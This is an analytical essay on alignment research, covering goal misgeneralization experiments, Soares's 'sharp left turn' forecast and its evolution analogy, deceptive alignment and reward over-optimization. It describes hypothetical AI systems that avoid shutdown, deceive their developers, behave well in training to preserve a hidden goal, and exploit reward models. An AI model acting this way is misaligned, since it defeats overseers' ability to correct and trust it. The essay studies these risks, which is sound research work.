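The theorem about average scores also applies equally to wrong goals and failures of ability. Suppose a mouse looks for the cheese in every maze but gets lost in one kind of maze, which makes up 10 of the 1,000 training levels. It also averages 0.99, so ordinary training can leave this flaw uncorrected too. Minimizing worst-case regret would penalize both mice, and researchers originally promoted this kind of training partly as a way to make *abilities* generalize.

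Training in these games tested the agents' abilities more often than their goals. Every CoinRun training level tested whether the agent could get past obstacles, but none tested whether it was pursuing the coin or the wall. The experiments therefore support the asymmetry claim only for training with the same imbalance. Training on text may have it too, but the game experiments don't show that, so the argument has to rest on the training data.

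### Goal, habit or missing skill

It is also debatable whether these agents had goals at all. The CoinRun agent had no memory and chose each action from a single frame, so it might only have learned to move right and jump over obstacles. The maze agent is a better candidate for having a goal. The walls differ from level to level, so it needs a new route to the corner each time, and "go to the corner" describes its behavior more briefly than any list of moves. But the network could have learned which way to turn in each layout without representing the corner as something to reach. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate or address systems that search over options using an objective of their own.

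They proposed a way to tell a purposeful policy from an aimless one. The method compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule that responds to its immediate surroundings. In a grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit for a path that led efficiently to the wrong square, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered.

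But the researchers scripted these paths rather than taking them from trained agents. The fixed rules could respond only to the square directly ahead, so a memorized table listing the correct turn for every position would also have been classified as goal pursuit. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments and that it is hard to say which goals it should consider.

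In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak, based partly on interviews with AI-safety researchers. All the examples she found came from demonstrations, and some involved very crude differences between training and test. They also showed only behavior, which doesn't reveal what goal a system has learned, if any. Victoria Krakovna, an interviewee and co-author of Shah and colleagues' paper, said that they use "goal misgeneralization" partly as a shorthand and that a system may simply be following the wrong heuristic.

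Hadshar also argues that failures of goal and capability often occur together. One image classifier was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues say one can interpret this as competent pursuit of the goal "detect rulers". But a classifier that detects rulers is also bad at detecting cancer, so its answers fit a failure of capability equally well.

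She concludes that systems with badly wrong goals are unlikely to reach the public if their performance also suffers. That is reassuring only if developers test them in situations where the proxy and the intended goal diverge. For example, the classifier that detected rulers instead of disease would have seemed accurate on photographs from the same source as its training data.

Hadshar offers two explanations for why the evidence was weak in 2023. Goal misgeneralization may not be a serious problem for AI systems, or it may become one only when they pursue goals more consistently than they did then. Experiments with simple game-playing agents can't show which explanation is right.

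### Planners that aim for impossible states

The asymmetry claim is about world models, but the agents that Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. trained have no separate world model. Their networks turn observations directly into actions. Langosco et al. write that capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward, respectively. But their tests measured the agents' behavior, and an agent may get past every obstacle without being able to predict much about the game.

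Some planning agents do have an explicit generative model, and their failures are harder to classify. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) created a game in which an agent must cross a field of lava traps, find a sword and a shield, and then defeat a monster. The agent can't drop either item. Its model proposes future states as targets, and the planner picks one to aim for. Some of these states are never possible, such as one with no agent in the game. Others were reachable earlier but no longer are, such as one without the sword after the agent has picked it up.

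In tests with one such planner, Zhao found that about 3% of the proposed targets were permanently impossible and about 5% were out of reach from the agent's current state. Even these few can do a lot of harm because the planner compares targets by how promising they look, and an impossible state may look like a shortcut to the monster. Another planner in the study strings several targets together, so a single impossible one can ruin the whole plan.

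An agent like this still has the final goal of defeating the monster, even though it seems to an observer to be pursuing the wrong thing. The error is in the targets its model proposes and in how it judges which ones it can reach. Zhao therefore connects the remedy to both kinds of failure. Rejecting bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization, while judging correctly whether a state is reachable is part of the agent's capability. Someone who looked only at behavior might count the failure as evidence for the asymmetry claim, although it began with a mistake in the world model.

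In Shah and colleagues' flight-booking example, by contrast, an assistant learns an explicit reward and knows the price and times of every flight exactly, so it can only be wrong about Alice's preferences. It learns how much she cares about price, stops and night flights from two of her past bookings. Both times she took a nonstop night flight although a cheaper one with a stop was available. Her strong dislike of stops explains both choices, so the data don't show whether she likes or dislikes paying more and flying at night. The assistant happens to infer that she likes both, so it books the worst flight on the next list.

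An agent like PlaNet, which has separate transition and reward models, would allow a more direct comparison. One could train it with the coin at the wall, then move the coin in some tests and change how far the agent jumps in others, and record how much each model's error grows. It is hard to decide how large a change in the jump is equivalent to moving the coin across the level, since a harsher shift can make either model look worse. Taking the test levels from designers who know nothing about the agent's training would reduce this problem, because nobody would have picked the shifts to favor one model.

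## The sharp left turn and the analogy with human evolution

In the game experiments, researchers changed only one detail of a level, so it was not very surprising that the agents' skills still worked. Soares's 2022 forecast of a *sharp left turn* is about a much more capable system, whose skills would still work when nearly everything around it is new. He supports the forecast mainly with an analogy to human evolution, and much of the dispute is about whether that analogy holds.

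### The OpenMind story

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that this AI could then threaten the world more or less by itself. He thinks it probably won't need training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

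His fictional team, OpenMind, trains AI systems in many video games and simulations and finds that they readily learn to pursue an objective the operators describe in English. The team also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. It gives them moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, and they learn to answer these just as well as any other kind of question. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy.

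Then one system's abilities begin to generalize far beyond the games. It can now pursue its objective in ways that never came up in training, and staying switched on helps with almost any objective. OpenMind's training has given the system little more than a reflex to leave when certain characters remove it, and Soares expects the incentive to stay on to outweigh that reflex. The system starts to avoid shutdown and deceives the team when that is useful.

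The AI doesn't have to redesign itself for this to happen. Humans became far more capable than other animals without understanding their own brains well enough to improve them. Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack.

He calls the system's alignment shallow, which suggests that its goal was flawed all along, but he also thinks that growing ability damages the goal itself. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of his essay, proposes a way training could cause this damage. Early in training, a network may contain many rough heuristics that together push toward some set of goals. A coherent agent that plans ahead would score better, so training moves the network toward one. But the coherent agent would store its goals in a different form, and nothing in the training step carries the old goals over. The reviewer admits that they have not worked on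 the problem and do not understand it well.

Training would still limit which goals the new agent could have. If OpenMind keeps running its shutdown exercises during the change, an agent that resists removal from a game will score badly, and training will select against it. The proposed mechanism would therefore lead either to a proxy goal that produces the intended behavior in the exercises, or to deception, with the agent hiding how its goals differ from the intended ones.

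### Claims that can come apart

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong later split the forecast into three main claims:

- An AI's abilities generalize far, to many domains that its training never targeted.
- Alignment techniques that used to work stop working during this transition.
- Humans fail to intervene, because they don't notice in time or because they notice and can't find a remedy in time.

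Abilities might also spread to all domains at once, or spread abruptly. Krakovna and her co-authors treat both as optional additions that would raise the risk.

They suggest several ways abilities could spread so far. An AI might do much of its learning outside training, for instance by writing notes that it reads later, much as human culture came to advance faster than human genes. Alignment techniques that adjust the network's weights wouldn't act on what the AI learned from its notes. Progress could also be abrupt if many skills improved steadily but one missing skill held them all back until the AI gained it. For example, an AI that suddenly understood how its developers train and use it could use its existing skills in new plans.

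In a later comment, Krakovna described the sharp left turn as a special case of the scenario that many alignment researchers share, in which a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. The table lists what she thinks the shared scenario requires, and adds what the asymmetry claim requires.

| Claim | Shared catastrophe scenario | Asymmetry claim |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities generalize far | Required | Abilities need only generalize further than the goal |
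| Abilities spread to all domains at once | Not required | Not required |
| Abilities spread abruptly | Not required | Not required |
| Alignment techniques stop working | A weaker version is probably required | A weaker version is required: the trained goal fails somewhere that the abilities don't |
| Humans fail to intervene | Required | Not required |

In the weaker version, alignment techniques fail in some way on a more powerful system, but not necessarily because such systems need a completely different kind of technique. For example, tools for inspecting a network might fail to detect its deceptive reasoning.

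A slow and uneven rise in ability would therefore count against the version of the forecast in which ability leaps abruptly, but not against the asymmetry claim. An AI that improved over twenty years under close supervision could still keep its skills and lose its intended goal in each new field it entered, though its developers would have more chances to correct it. An abrupt leap in ability would not support the asymmetry claim if the intended goal generalized as far as the ability did.

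### What evolution selected for and what people want

Natural selection favored our ancestors who were good at passing on their genes. Biologists call this ability *inclusive genetic fitness*, which also counts the copies of a gene that relatives carry. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment both tended to produce descendants. They couldn't have been pursuing genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it.

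People today understand the concept of fitness but don't aim to maximize it. They use contraception, and they would object if someone told them to stop enjoying food and eat according to a fitness calculation. Byrnes remarks in *Sharp left turn discourse* that people who wanted to maximize their fitness would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Soares adds that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but don't want to replace their love of good meals with a desire for fitness. Humans' world models kept improving far outside the conditions that shaped them, but nothing brought their goals into line with what evolution had selected for.

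In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The modest claim is that humans don't literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The stronger claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. He thinks the stronger claim is more open to argument. The evolution analogy was still central to his thinking three years later, when he said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he and Yudkowsky used it in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

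Even if both claims are true, human evolution is a single case. It shows that selecting for one thing can produce highly capable minds that want something else, but not how often that happens. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that any successful approach to alignment will exploit some difference between evolution and AI development, so researchers can't use the human example to predict which approaches will fail unless someone works out which differences matter.

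One difference from machine learning is that evolution had to shape human drives before there was a mind able to represent genetic fitness. *Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests a closer analogy, in which evolution selects among whole brains that already have all the relevant concepts. If human technology stood still and selection ran for far longer, the people who came to dominate might value their genetic fitness for its own sake, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might pursue fitness only to gain power for long-term plans of their own. All three kinds of people would leave many descendants, so even in this version selection doesn't determine what people end up wanting.

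### Pope's objection

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the human leap had a specific cause that is absent from AI development. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies. Only a slight change in the species' genes carries over to the next generation. Once humans could pass on knowledge through culture, they lost much less of it.

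Pope estimates how much difference this made. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate assumes that a brain update contributes at least as much as a generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably contributes more, but he offers no measurement.

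AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into millions of small learners that they delete one after another. Researchers have tried putting an inner learner inside an outer one, and Pope describes one such method that used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer one. Later work removed nearly all of the inner-loop computation and got about the same performance. Pope writes that to repeat evolution's mistake, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training signal did not account for human values, give it billions of times more optimizing power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

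Pope's second objection bears more directly on the asymmetry claim. The CoinRun agents had stopped learning before they encountered levels with the coin moved, but no human stopped learning in the ancestral environment and then entered the modern one. A child in prehistoric Africa learned to want honey and fruit, and a child today learns to want ice cream, but their brains learned from different experience. Pope describes them as separate training runs. If he is right, modern tastes are no evidence that learned goals fail to carry over to new situations.

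In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) objects to Pope's conclusion that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. He argues that if understanding the cause of one case disqualified it as evidence about others, people would have to give up most arguments from comparable cases. This is a fair reply to such a sweeping conclusion, but it doesn't make human evolution good evidence that AI capabilities will leap abruptly, because Pope names the cause of the human leap and gives reasons to think that AI development lacks it.

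The cause of the human jump may yet appear in AI. Some newer language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a reader has asked whether this brings AI closer to evolution's arrangement, in which one learning process contains another. A model that works something out and then discards it has the same limitation as Pope's animals, and a way of keeping the results would do for models what culture did for humans. The size of the resulting jump would depend on how much useful learning these models now discard. It is unlikely to come near a factor of 100,000, because the models already start with most of what humans have written down.

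Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast by other routes. AI systems might contribute more to AI research than people do, or might gather new data to train themselves on. He considers gathering new data riskier, because a model's values depend much more on its data than on its architecture. But he expects alignment techniques to keep working through advances that come from AI research. He lists eight such techniques, including training on human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as better ways to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. He expects no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance. The main exception is methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He suggests picking pairs at random and measuring whether the advance weakens the technique.

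Most of the advances on Pope's list are improvements in how engineers build and train a model. The OpenMind story is about abilities a trained system gains, such as recognizing when it is being tested or evading its operators' control. A technique could pass all 88 of Pope's comparisons and still fail on a system with those abilities. His experiment would still be worth running, because a technique that failed under ordinary engineering changes would be unlikely to work under larger ones.

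### Have humans abandoned reproduction?

Other critics deny that evolution failed. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures the success of a species by how many copies of its genes exist, and estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. Few people consciously aim at fitness, but he thinks only the result matters. If intelligence regularly led species to stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. He concedes that the human record is a biased sample, because only a species that survived can look back at its own record.

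Several commenters reply that evolution favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes with the most copies. One of them imagines a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbors, while each copy slightly lowers everyone's number of offspring. The gene spreads through the whole population even if the species dies out as a result. By the relative measure, people who could have many more children and choose not to are clearly not maximizing their fitness. Cannell answers that selection also works on larger groups, which have evolved defenses against such genes, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure.

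In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) rejects the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. Evolution gave people particular drives, and fitness measures how strongly selection favored those drives. People still have them (they like sweet things, eat when they are hungry and enjoy sex), so Sotala reads the human case as a sign that alignment generalizes robustly.

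Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, takes a broader view of selection, in which it favors whatever tends to exist and go on existing. Humans might spread to other galaxies and last for an extremely long time, which she thinks is remarkable for a species that runs on crude urges from 200,000 years ago. She doesn't claim that people are trying as hard as they could, or that they are safe from destroying themselves.

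A commenter on Grace's essay points out that survival and expansion are useful for nearly any goal, so it isn't surprising that most humans want them. This is a serious difficulty for Cannell too, because evolution's criterion happens to reward things that capable creatures would pursue anyway, such as staying alive and controlling resources. An AI with an arbitrary goal also has reasons to survive and expand, but no comparable reason to look after people. Cannell and Grace may be right that humanity scores well by evolution's criterion, but this offers little reassurance about AI.

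The exchange also shows that judging whether a goal has generalized depends heavily on what one takes the intended goal to be. If people one day replaced their DNA with some other molecule, this could be seen as either defeating evolution's purpose or fulfilling it. Another commenter notes that both interpretations fit the historical record equally well, just as "go to the wall" and "get the coin" both fit CoinRun's training levels. The question has no correct answer for evolution, which never intended anything, but AI developers do have a goal in mind, and their systems can fail to pursue it.

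### Ev comes back

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions, and in *Sharp left turn discourse* he builds a different comparison, starting from how people make progress. If mathematicians spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. They generate ideas, select those that hold up, and build further ideas on those. Computer programs can do the same in chess, where the rules determine who has won, and in formal mathematics, where software can check a proof. People made progress in mathematics for centuries without such software because they can judge whether an idea makes sense. Their judgment improves with practice, and it also works in fields such as law and business, where no perfect checker exists.

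An agent that keeps doing this changes its own situation. Humans invented contraceptive pills, video games and ice cream, none of which existed in prehistoric Africa. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the researchers caused the shift by moving the coin. The tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues caused a small shift itself when it became skilled enough to cut down the whole forest.

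Byrnes's story replaces evolution with a designer called Ev, a demigod who is clever but not all-knowing. About 100,000 years ago, Ev sets out to build humans who will have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns during life, and innate drives for it to learn from, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sugar. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, adjusts it until she is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds people who stay indoors exploring video games instead of going out to explore the countryside, and who take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

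Some animals and plants have behaved in ways that would have been hard to predict from their evolutionary history, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived. Occasionally a species caused the change itself, for example by digging so many holes that it altered the soil. Human behavior would have been the hardest to predict.

Pope's objection that natural selection doesn't resemble AI training doesn't apply to Ev, who writes a learning algorithm and a reward function, tests them and releases the result, much as an AI developer might. Pope also argues that the human leap happened once, when culture removed a bottleneck, and that AI developers have already removed the corresponding one. Byrnes replies that if Ev went away for another 100,000 years, she would be even more surprised on her return, because people are still inventing things. Language models absorb and produce many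 ideas, but he thought that those of early 2025 still lacked the other two steps.

The two also disagree about what limits an AI that learns by itself. Pope expects it to need new data from each new field, which would slow it down and make its progress easier to follow. Byrnes answers that some scientists have always made far more progress than others from the same number of measurements, and that published papers contain plenty of data nobody has analyzed properly. An AI with good judgment might therefore make a lot of progress before it had to run an experiment.

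Pope's point about separate training runs is harder to answer. In Ev's world, too, each child learns anew, so a modern adult's love of video games comes from the same innate drives producing new desires in new surroundings, not from an ancient goal that failed to carry over. Byrnes can reply that the AI he has in mind would never stop learning, so everything it met after release would be further training. But then Ev's mistake was to choose drives whose later effects she couldn't foresee, which is closer to a badly chosen reward than to a learned goal that generalized poorly. The story is therefore weaker evidence for the asymmetry claim than it first appears, although the result might be equally bad for the people living with such an AI.

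The story about Ev also shows only that she would be surprised. Byrnes says readers can decide whether she would be pleased, since she is fictional and many different aims would have led her to the same design. She was also away for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can inspect a system, test it before release and watch it afterward. Byrnes doesn't expect testing to give much confidence, because he has seen a lot of human behavior and still has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. He takes supervision more seriously. It works best while humans take part in each round of new ideas, because they can then respond to an option when it first appears.

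### What could refute the forecast

In a footnote, Soares himself raises the objection that his view may be unfalsifiable. Good answers to moral questions from an AI wouldn't reassure him, and he explains why by comparison with animals. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that doesn't make a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence any more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. He might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, but he doesn't specify them and expects to recognize them only when he sees them. A full superintelligence that stayed aligned would certainly convince him, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

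He deserves credit for naming in advance some evidence he would discount. But a forecaster who states no thresholds can always defer the prediction to the next model, which leaves critics no way to win the argument before it stops mattering. Optimists also can't easily settle the question with evidence from current models. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* acknowledges that the biggest objection to its hopeful account is that current AIs may behave well only because they aren't yet smart enough to take over.

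Byrnes's version is easier to test because he specifies what has to change. He expects the turn to come when AI systems can generate, select and accumulate ideas by themselves in any field. Researchers could let a system learn this way for months, in a field with no automatic checker, and compare its behavior at the start and the end. If it had learned a great deal and still did what its designers intended when it faced options it had invented, that would be real evidence against the forecast. If its behavior got worse as its knowledge grew, that would support the forecast. To test the asymmetry claim too, the researchers would have to check that the system's goal caused the decline, rather than a mistaken belief about what people wanted.

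### Abruptness and recent progress

Critics have asked Soares why a single AI would take control of the future when some larger organization would probably already have a slightly weaker one. He again points to human evolution, where the records for airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity among animals barely changed for ages, then rose sharply once humans built machines. That rise was abrupt on the timescale of evolution, but people took many thousands of years to get from stone tools to aircraft. The relevant measure for AI is how fast its abilities grow compared with the time developers need to notice and fix a problem.

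So far, overall measures of AI capability have risen quickly but without a sudden leap. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Capabilities Index. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. In "AI capabilities progress has sped up", Epoch reports that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It estimated this by fitting two straight lines to the scores, with the break in April 2024.

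In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) describes a similar pattern in the work of Anthropic's alignment researchers. At the beginning of 2025 they wrote most of their research code by hand. About a year later, Claude wrote almost all of it and had also taken over most of the transcript reading. Despite the speed of this change, Leike expects an automated alignment researcher to emerge from many small improvements to existing models, in a transition that "looks pretty continuous".

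These records count against the claim that abilities spread abruptly, at least up to the start of 2026. They don't test the claim that alignment techniques stop working, because neither measures a model's goals. A combined score can also hide a sudden improvement in one skill if many others improve slowly, and benchmarks might not cover the skill that had held the others back. Byrnes's version doesn't require an abrupt change either. He would bet on a transition that takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to squander the time.

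## The reply that values are learned along with the world model

Some researchers expect values to generalize further than skills, because people have preferences about many things that nobody can do yet. In *Sharp left turn discourse*, Byrnes gives the example that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is against anyone making one. An AI that had learned such preferences could apply them to plans well beyond its present abilities.

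These optimists also think a pretrained model learns the preferences even if no one tries to teach them. To predict human writing, it has to predict how people react to a broken promise, or to a surgeon who operates without asking. It therefore needs something like the concepts of harm and consent. Post-training may then only have to attach the model's goal to a concept already in its world model.

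A goal of this kind refers to a concept in the agent's world model. Suppose an agent wants to avoid whatever its world model classifies as harm to people. When it learns that lead in paint poisons children, it starts avoiding lead paint without further training on values. A better world model makes this agent behave better, whereas the invented agent that wanted to reach the wall found fewer coins as its predictions improved.

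If an agent has a separate component that scores situations, engineers might attach the goal by hand. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a proposal to get the trained agent to think about human flourishing, then set the scoring component to value that thought as highly as possible. Companies mostly train models on examples and ratings instead, so the training itself would have to find the right concept.

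### Pointing to a concept

Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it *corrigible alignment*. The system might learn the training objective as a fact about its surroundings, and training might then change its goal to point to that knowledge. Training might instead write the objective directly into the goal, but pointing takes less space because the system can fill in the details from what it observes. However, the goal would point to the training objective, which may differ from what the programmers intended.

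Knowing the objective could also help an agent keep a different goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that plays five rounds on a small grid. Its designers want it to go to corner A, it wants to go to corner B, and training can change it only after each of the first two rounds. If it heads for B at once, training corrects its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. An agent that knows all this behaves perfectly in training, so training doesn't correct its goal.

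For this to happen, the agent must care about later rounds, know what its training rewards and expect the training to end. Starting with a pretrained model may help, because it learns about human values before it has much of a goal to protect. Post-training could then attach its goal to the right concept before it has any reason to pretend. But if early post-training instills a wrong goal, the model can use its knowledge of human values to hide that goal.

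John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) explains why a model can contain human values without giving anyone a way to point to them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but it wouldn't show which part of the simulation the values were. Likewise, a molecular simulation of a forest wouldn't show which parts were trees. Yet neural networks do represent trees simply, for example as the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a summary that keeps the information that matters at a distance and drops the rest, such as the position of each molecule. A network with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict anything far away.

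He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction would also contain a simple representation of human values. The idea is more plausible for particular things people value, such as health or friendship, than for human values as a whole. People can usually recognize pain or friendship from a few examples, but they disagree about how much of one good thing to give up for another.

### What ratings could attach the goal to

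Any data about what people want records something slightly different, such as what raters approve of. Wentworth hopes that a system in training would use its concept of human values anyway, as "a proxy for our proxy", because the concept is a ready-made way to predict the ratings. The ratings would have to be good enough to lead the system to the concept, but noisy enough that it doesn't learn that a model of the raters fits the ratings even better. He warns that such data may not exist.

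An invented example that uses the earlier formula for description length shows what this depends on. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe a goal that refers to human values, 10 bits to describe a crude goal such as "write long, polite answers", and 35 bits to describe a goal that refers to the raters' approval, mistakes included. The crude goal conflicts with human values in 10% of training cases, and the raters make a systematic mistake in 1%.

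| Recorded ratings match the raters' real opinions | Human values overtake the crude goal after | The raters' approval overtakes human values after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | about 40 cases | about 590 cases |
| 60% of the time | about 850 cases | about 13,000 cases |

As Wentworth suggests, noise lets developers train on more comparisons before the raters' approval overtakes human values. But training on hundreds of thousands of comparisons would still take them far past that point. Better raters would help more. If raters made a systematic mistake in only 1 case in 100,000, their approval would take nearly 600,000 cases to overtake human values with the less noisy ratings.

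Wentworth put the chance of success at 10% to 20% if the network contains a simple representation of values, and at about 10% overall. He expected developers to try various objectives and keep the systems that seemed to do what people want, which could favor systems that only look well behaved. Developers couldn't be sure which kind they had. But if the method worked, he thought it would produce a better result than many deliberate methods could, because the AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values and could help design its successor without passing on a distorted goal.

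### Arguments from reward models, people and caution

Byrnes names Beren Millidge as a leading proponent of the view that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. Millidge gave five arguments for it in 2024, one of which is that reward models are easy to build. Developers often add a small component, sometimes only a single layer, to a large language model to score answers, and the scores are good enough to be useful.

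But the added component can be small because the underlying language model already does most of the computation needed to produce the score. This supports the idea that the model contains concepts such as helpfulness in a form that training can easily use. It is weaker evidence that the score stays accurate in unfamiliar situations.

Millidge also argues that almost all human problems come from not knowing what one wants or being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. Byrnes gives an example that points the other way. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and he believes the risk of a catastrophic leak is far out of proportion to the benefits. They could stop this research, but they apparently judge it worthwhile.

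Millidge also argues that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about. But these are the children's own desires. A child who wants only candy will want it in every new store, whatever the parents hoped the child would want. This shows that a goal can generalize well, but the asymmetry claim is about whether the *intended* goal does.

His argument from caution is more promising. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually lose little, whereas one that is unsure how the world works has to explore to get anything done. Theory partly supports him. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a proof that training on the best-fitting estimate of a reward can fail where training on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data covers the relevant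 cases.

However, the system has to notice that it is unsure. Alice's assistant had arranged many happy evenings in restaurants, and unless it saw that the pandemic mattered, it would have been confident about the next one. Too much caution is also a problem, because an AI that treats everything unfamiliar as bad won't do much that is new, and in an emergency doing nothing may be the worst choice.

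### When judging is easier than doing

Millidge's remaining argument, that judging is easier than doing, has the best experimental support. Checking a finished Sudoku is much faster than solving one. Computer scientists widely believe that, for some problems, checking a solution is fundamentally easier than finding one. If values are like this, an AI could learn to judge outcomes long before it could bring them about.

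*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) studies this *generation-verification gap* in language models. Developers can train a model directly on people's comparisons of answers, or use the comparisons to train a reward model that ranks new answers for further training. The reward model can't add information about what people prefer, and the paper proves that both methods give the same result under ideal conditions. In practice, the method with the reward model works better. The paper tests six explanations and finds the most support for the one based on the gap, that the reward model is simpler to learn and that learning it first leaves fewer candidates for the final model.

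The experiments used small language models that learned to write summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged how often their summaries beat a reference summary. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also includes two tasks designed to remove the gap.

| Task | Direct training on comparisons | Further training with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Full summaries, model with 1.4 billion parameters | Wins 49.7% | Wins 59.3% |
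| Full summaries, model with 2.8 billion parameters | Wins 54.9% | Wins 59.4% |
| Two-word summaries | Wins 21.9% | Wins 23.2% |
| Matching the words of a hidden summary | Scores 0.354 | Scores 0.352 |

Writing a two-word summary involves so few choices that a model able to recognize the best one can more or less produce it. In the last task, the score depends on how many words of a hidden summary the model reproduces in the right order. A judge would have to know the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. In both tasks, judging a summary is about as hard as writing one, so the reward model helps little or not at all.

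The size of the reward model mattered little. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was almost as good as one with 6.9 billion at picking the best summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. This supports Millidge's point about small reward models, although the paper notes that developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the models they train.

The gap is widest when the finished work has to meet a simple standard but takes many steps to produce. In the paper's maze example, learning to judge routes only requires seeing that people prefer those that reach the goal without going through a wall, while learning to walk through the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

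Many decisions that matter to people don't fit this pattern. It is easy to say that a world without malaria would be better, but much harder to judge a particular plan to release modified mosquitoes, because the result depends on what the mosquitoes will do over several decades. Judging the plan requires a forecast as well as values, and making the forecast may be as hard as making the plan.

These experiments also test the asymmetry claim only indirectly, because they compare reward models with policies, while the claim compares goals with world models and planning skill. They mainly show how much reward models and policies each gain from a fixed set of comparisons. The paper did find that reward models that were more accurate on familiar data also chose better among summaries from other sources, but the task was still summarizing. It remarks that neither policies nor reward models seem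 to generalize very well to unfamiliar data, given how often reward models fail when a system optimizes against them.

### What happens when a system optimizes the score

Millidge concedes that a reward model may have weaknesses, and that a much more powerful policy could find them if nothing else restrains it from optimizing the score. This can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average, as the earlier example of a single overrated state showed. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, language models may then give long, repetitive or exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike.

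In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this *over-optimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimized language models against those. As a language model's answers moved away from its original ones, their score from the first reward model at first rose with the square root of the distance, then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that the problem appears both in reinforcement learning and when a system merely picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

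Newer methods have not removed the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines across model sizes and training methods, including methods that don't use a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the average gain in true quality over the original system is at most

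σ √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, and K is the optimization budget, which limits how far the system may move from its original answers. While K is the smaller term, optimizing harder can bring a gain. Once K exceeds the other term, the comparisons can't support further gain, and optimizing harder only risks exploiting errors.

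The limit rises slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the logarithm of that number. If pM is 1,000, the limit is about 3.9σ, and a thousand times as many comparisons raise it only to about 5.4σ.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons. Curves of the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

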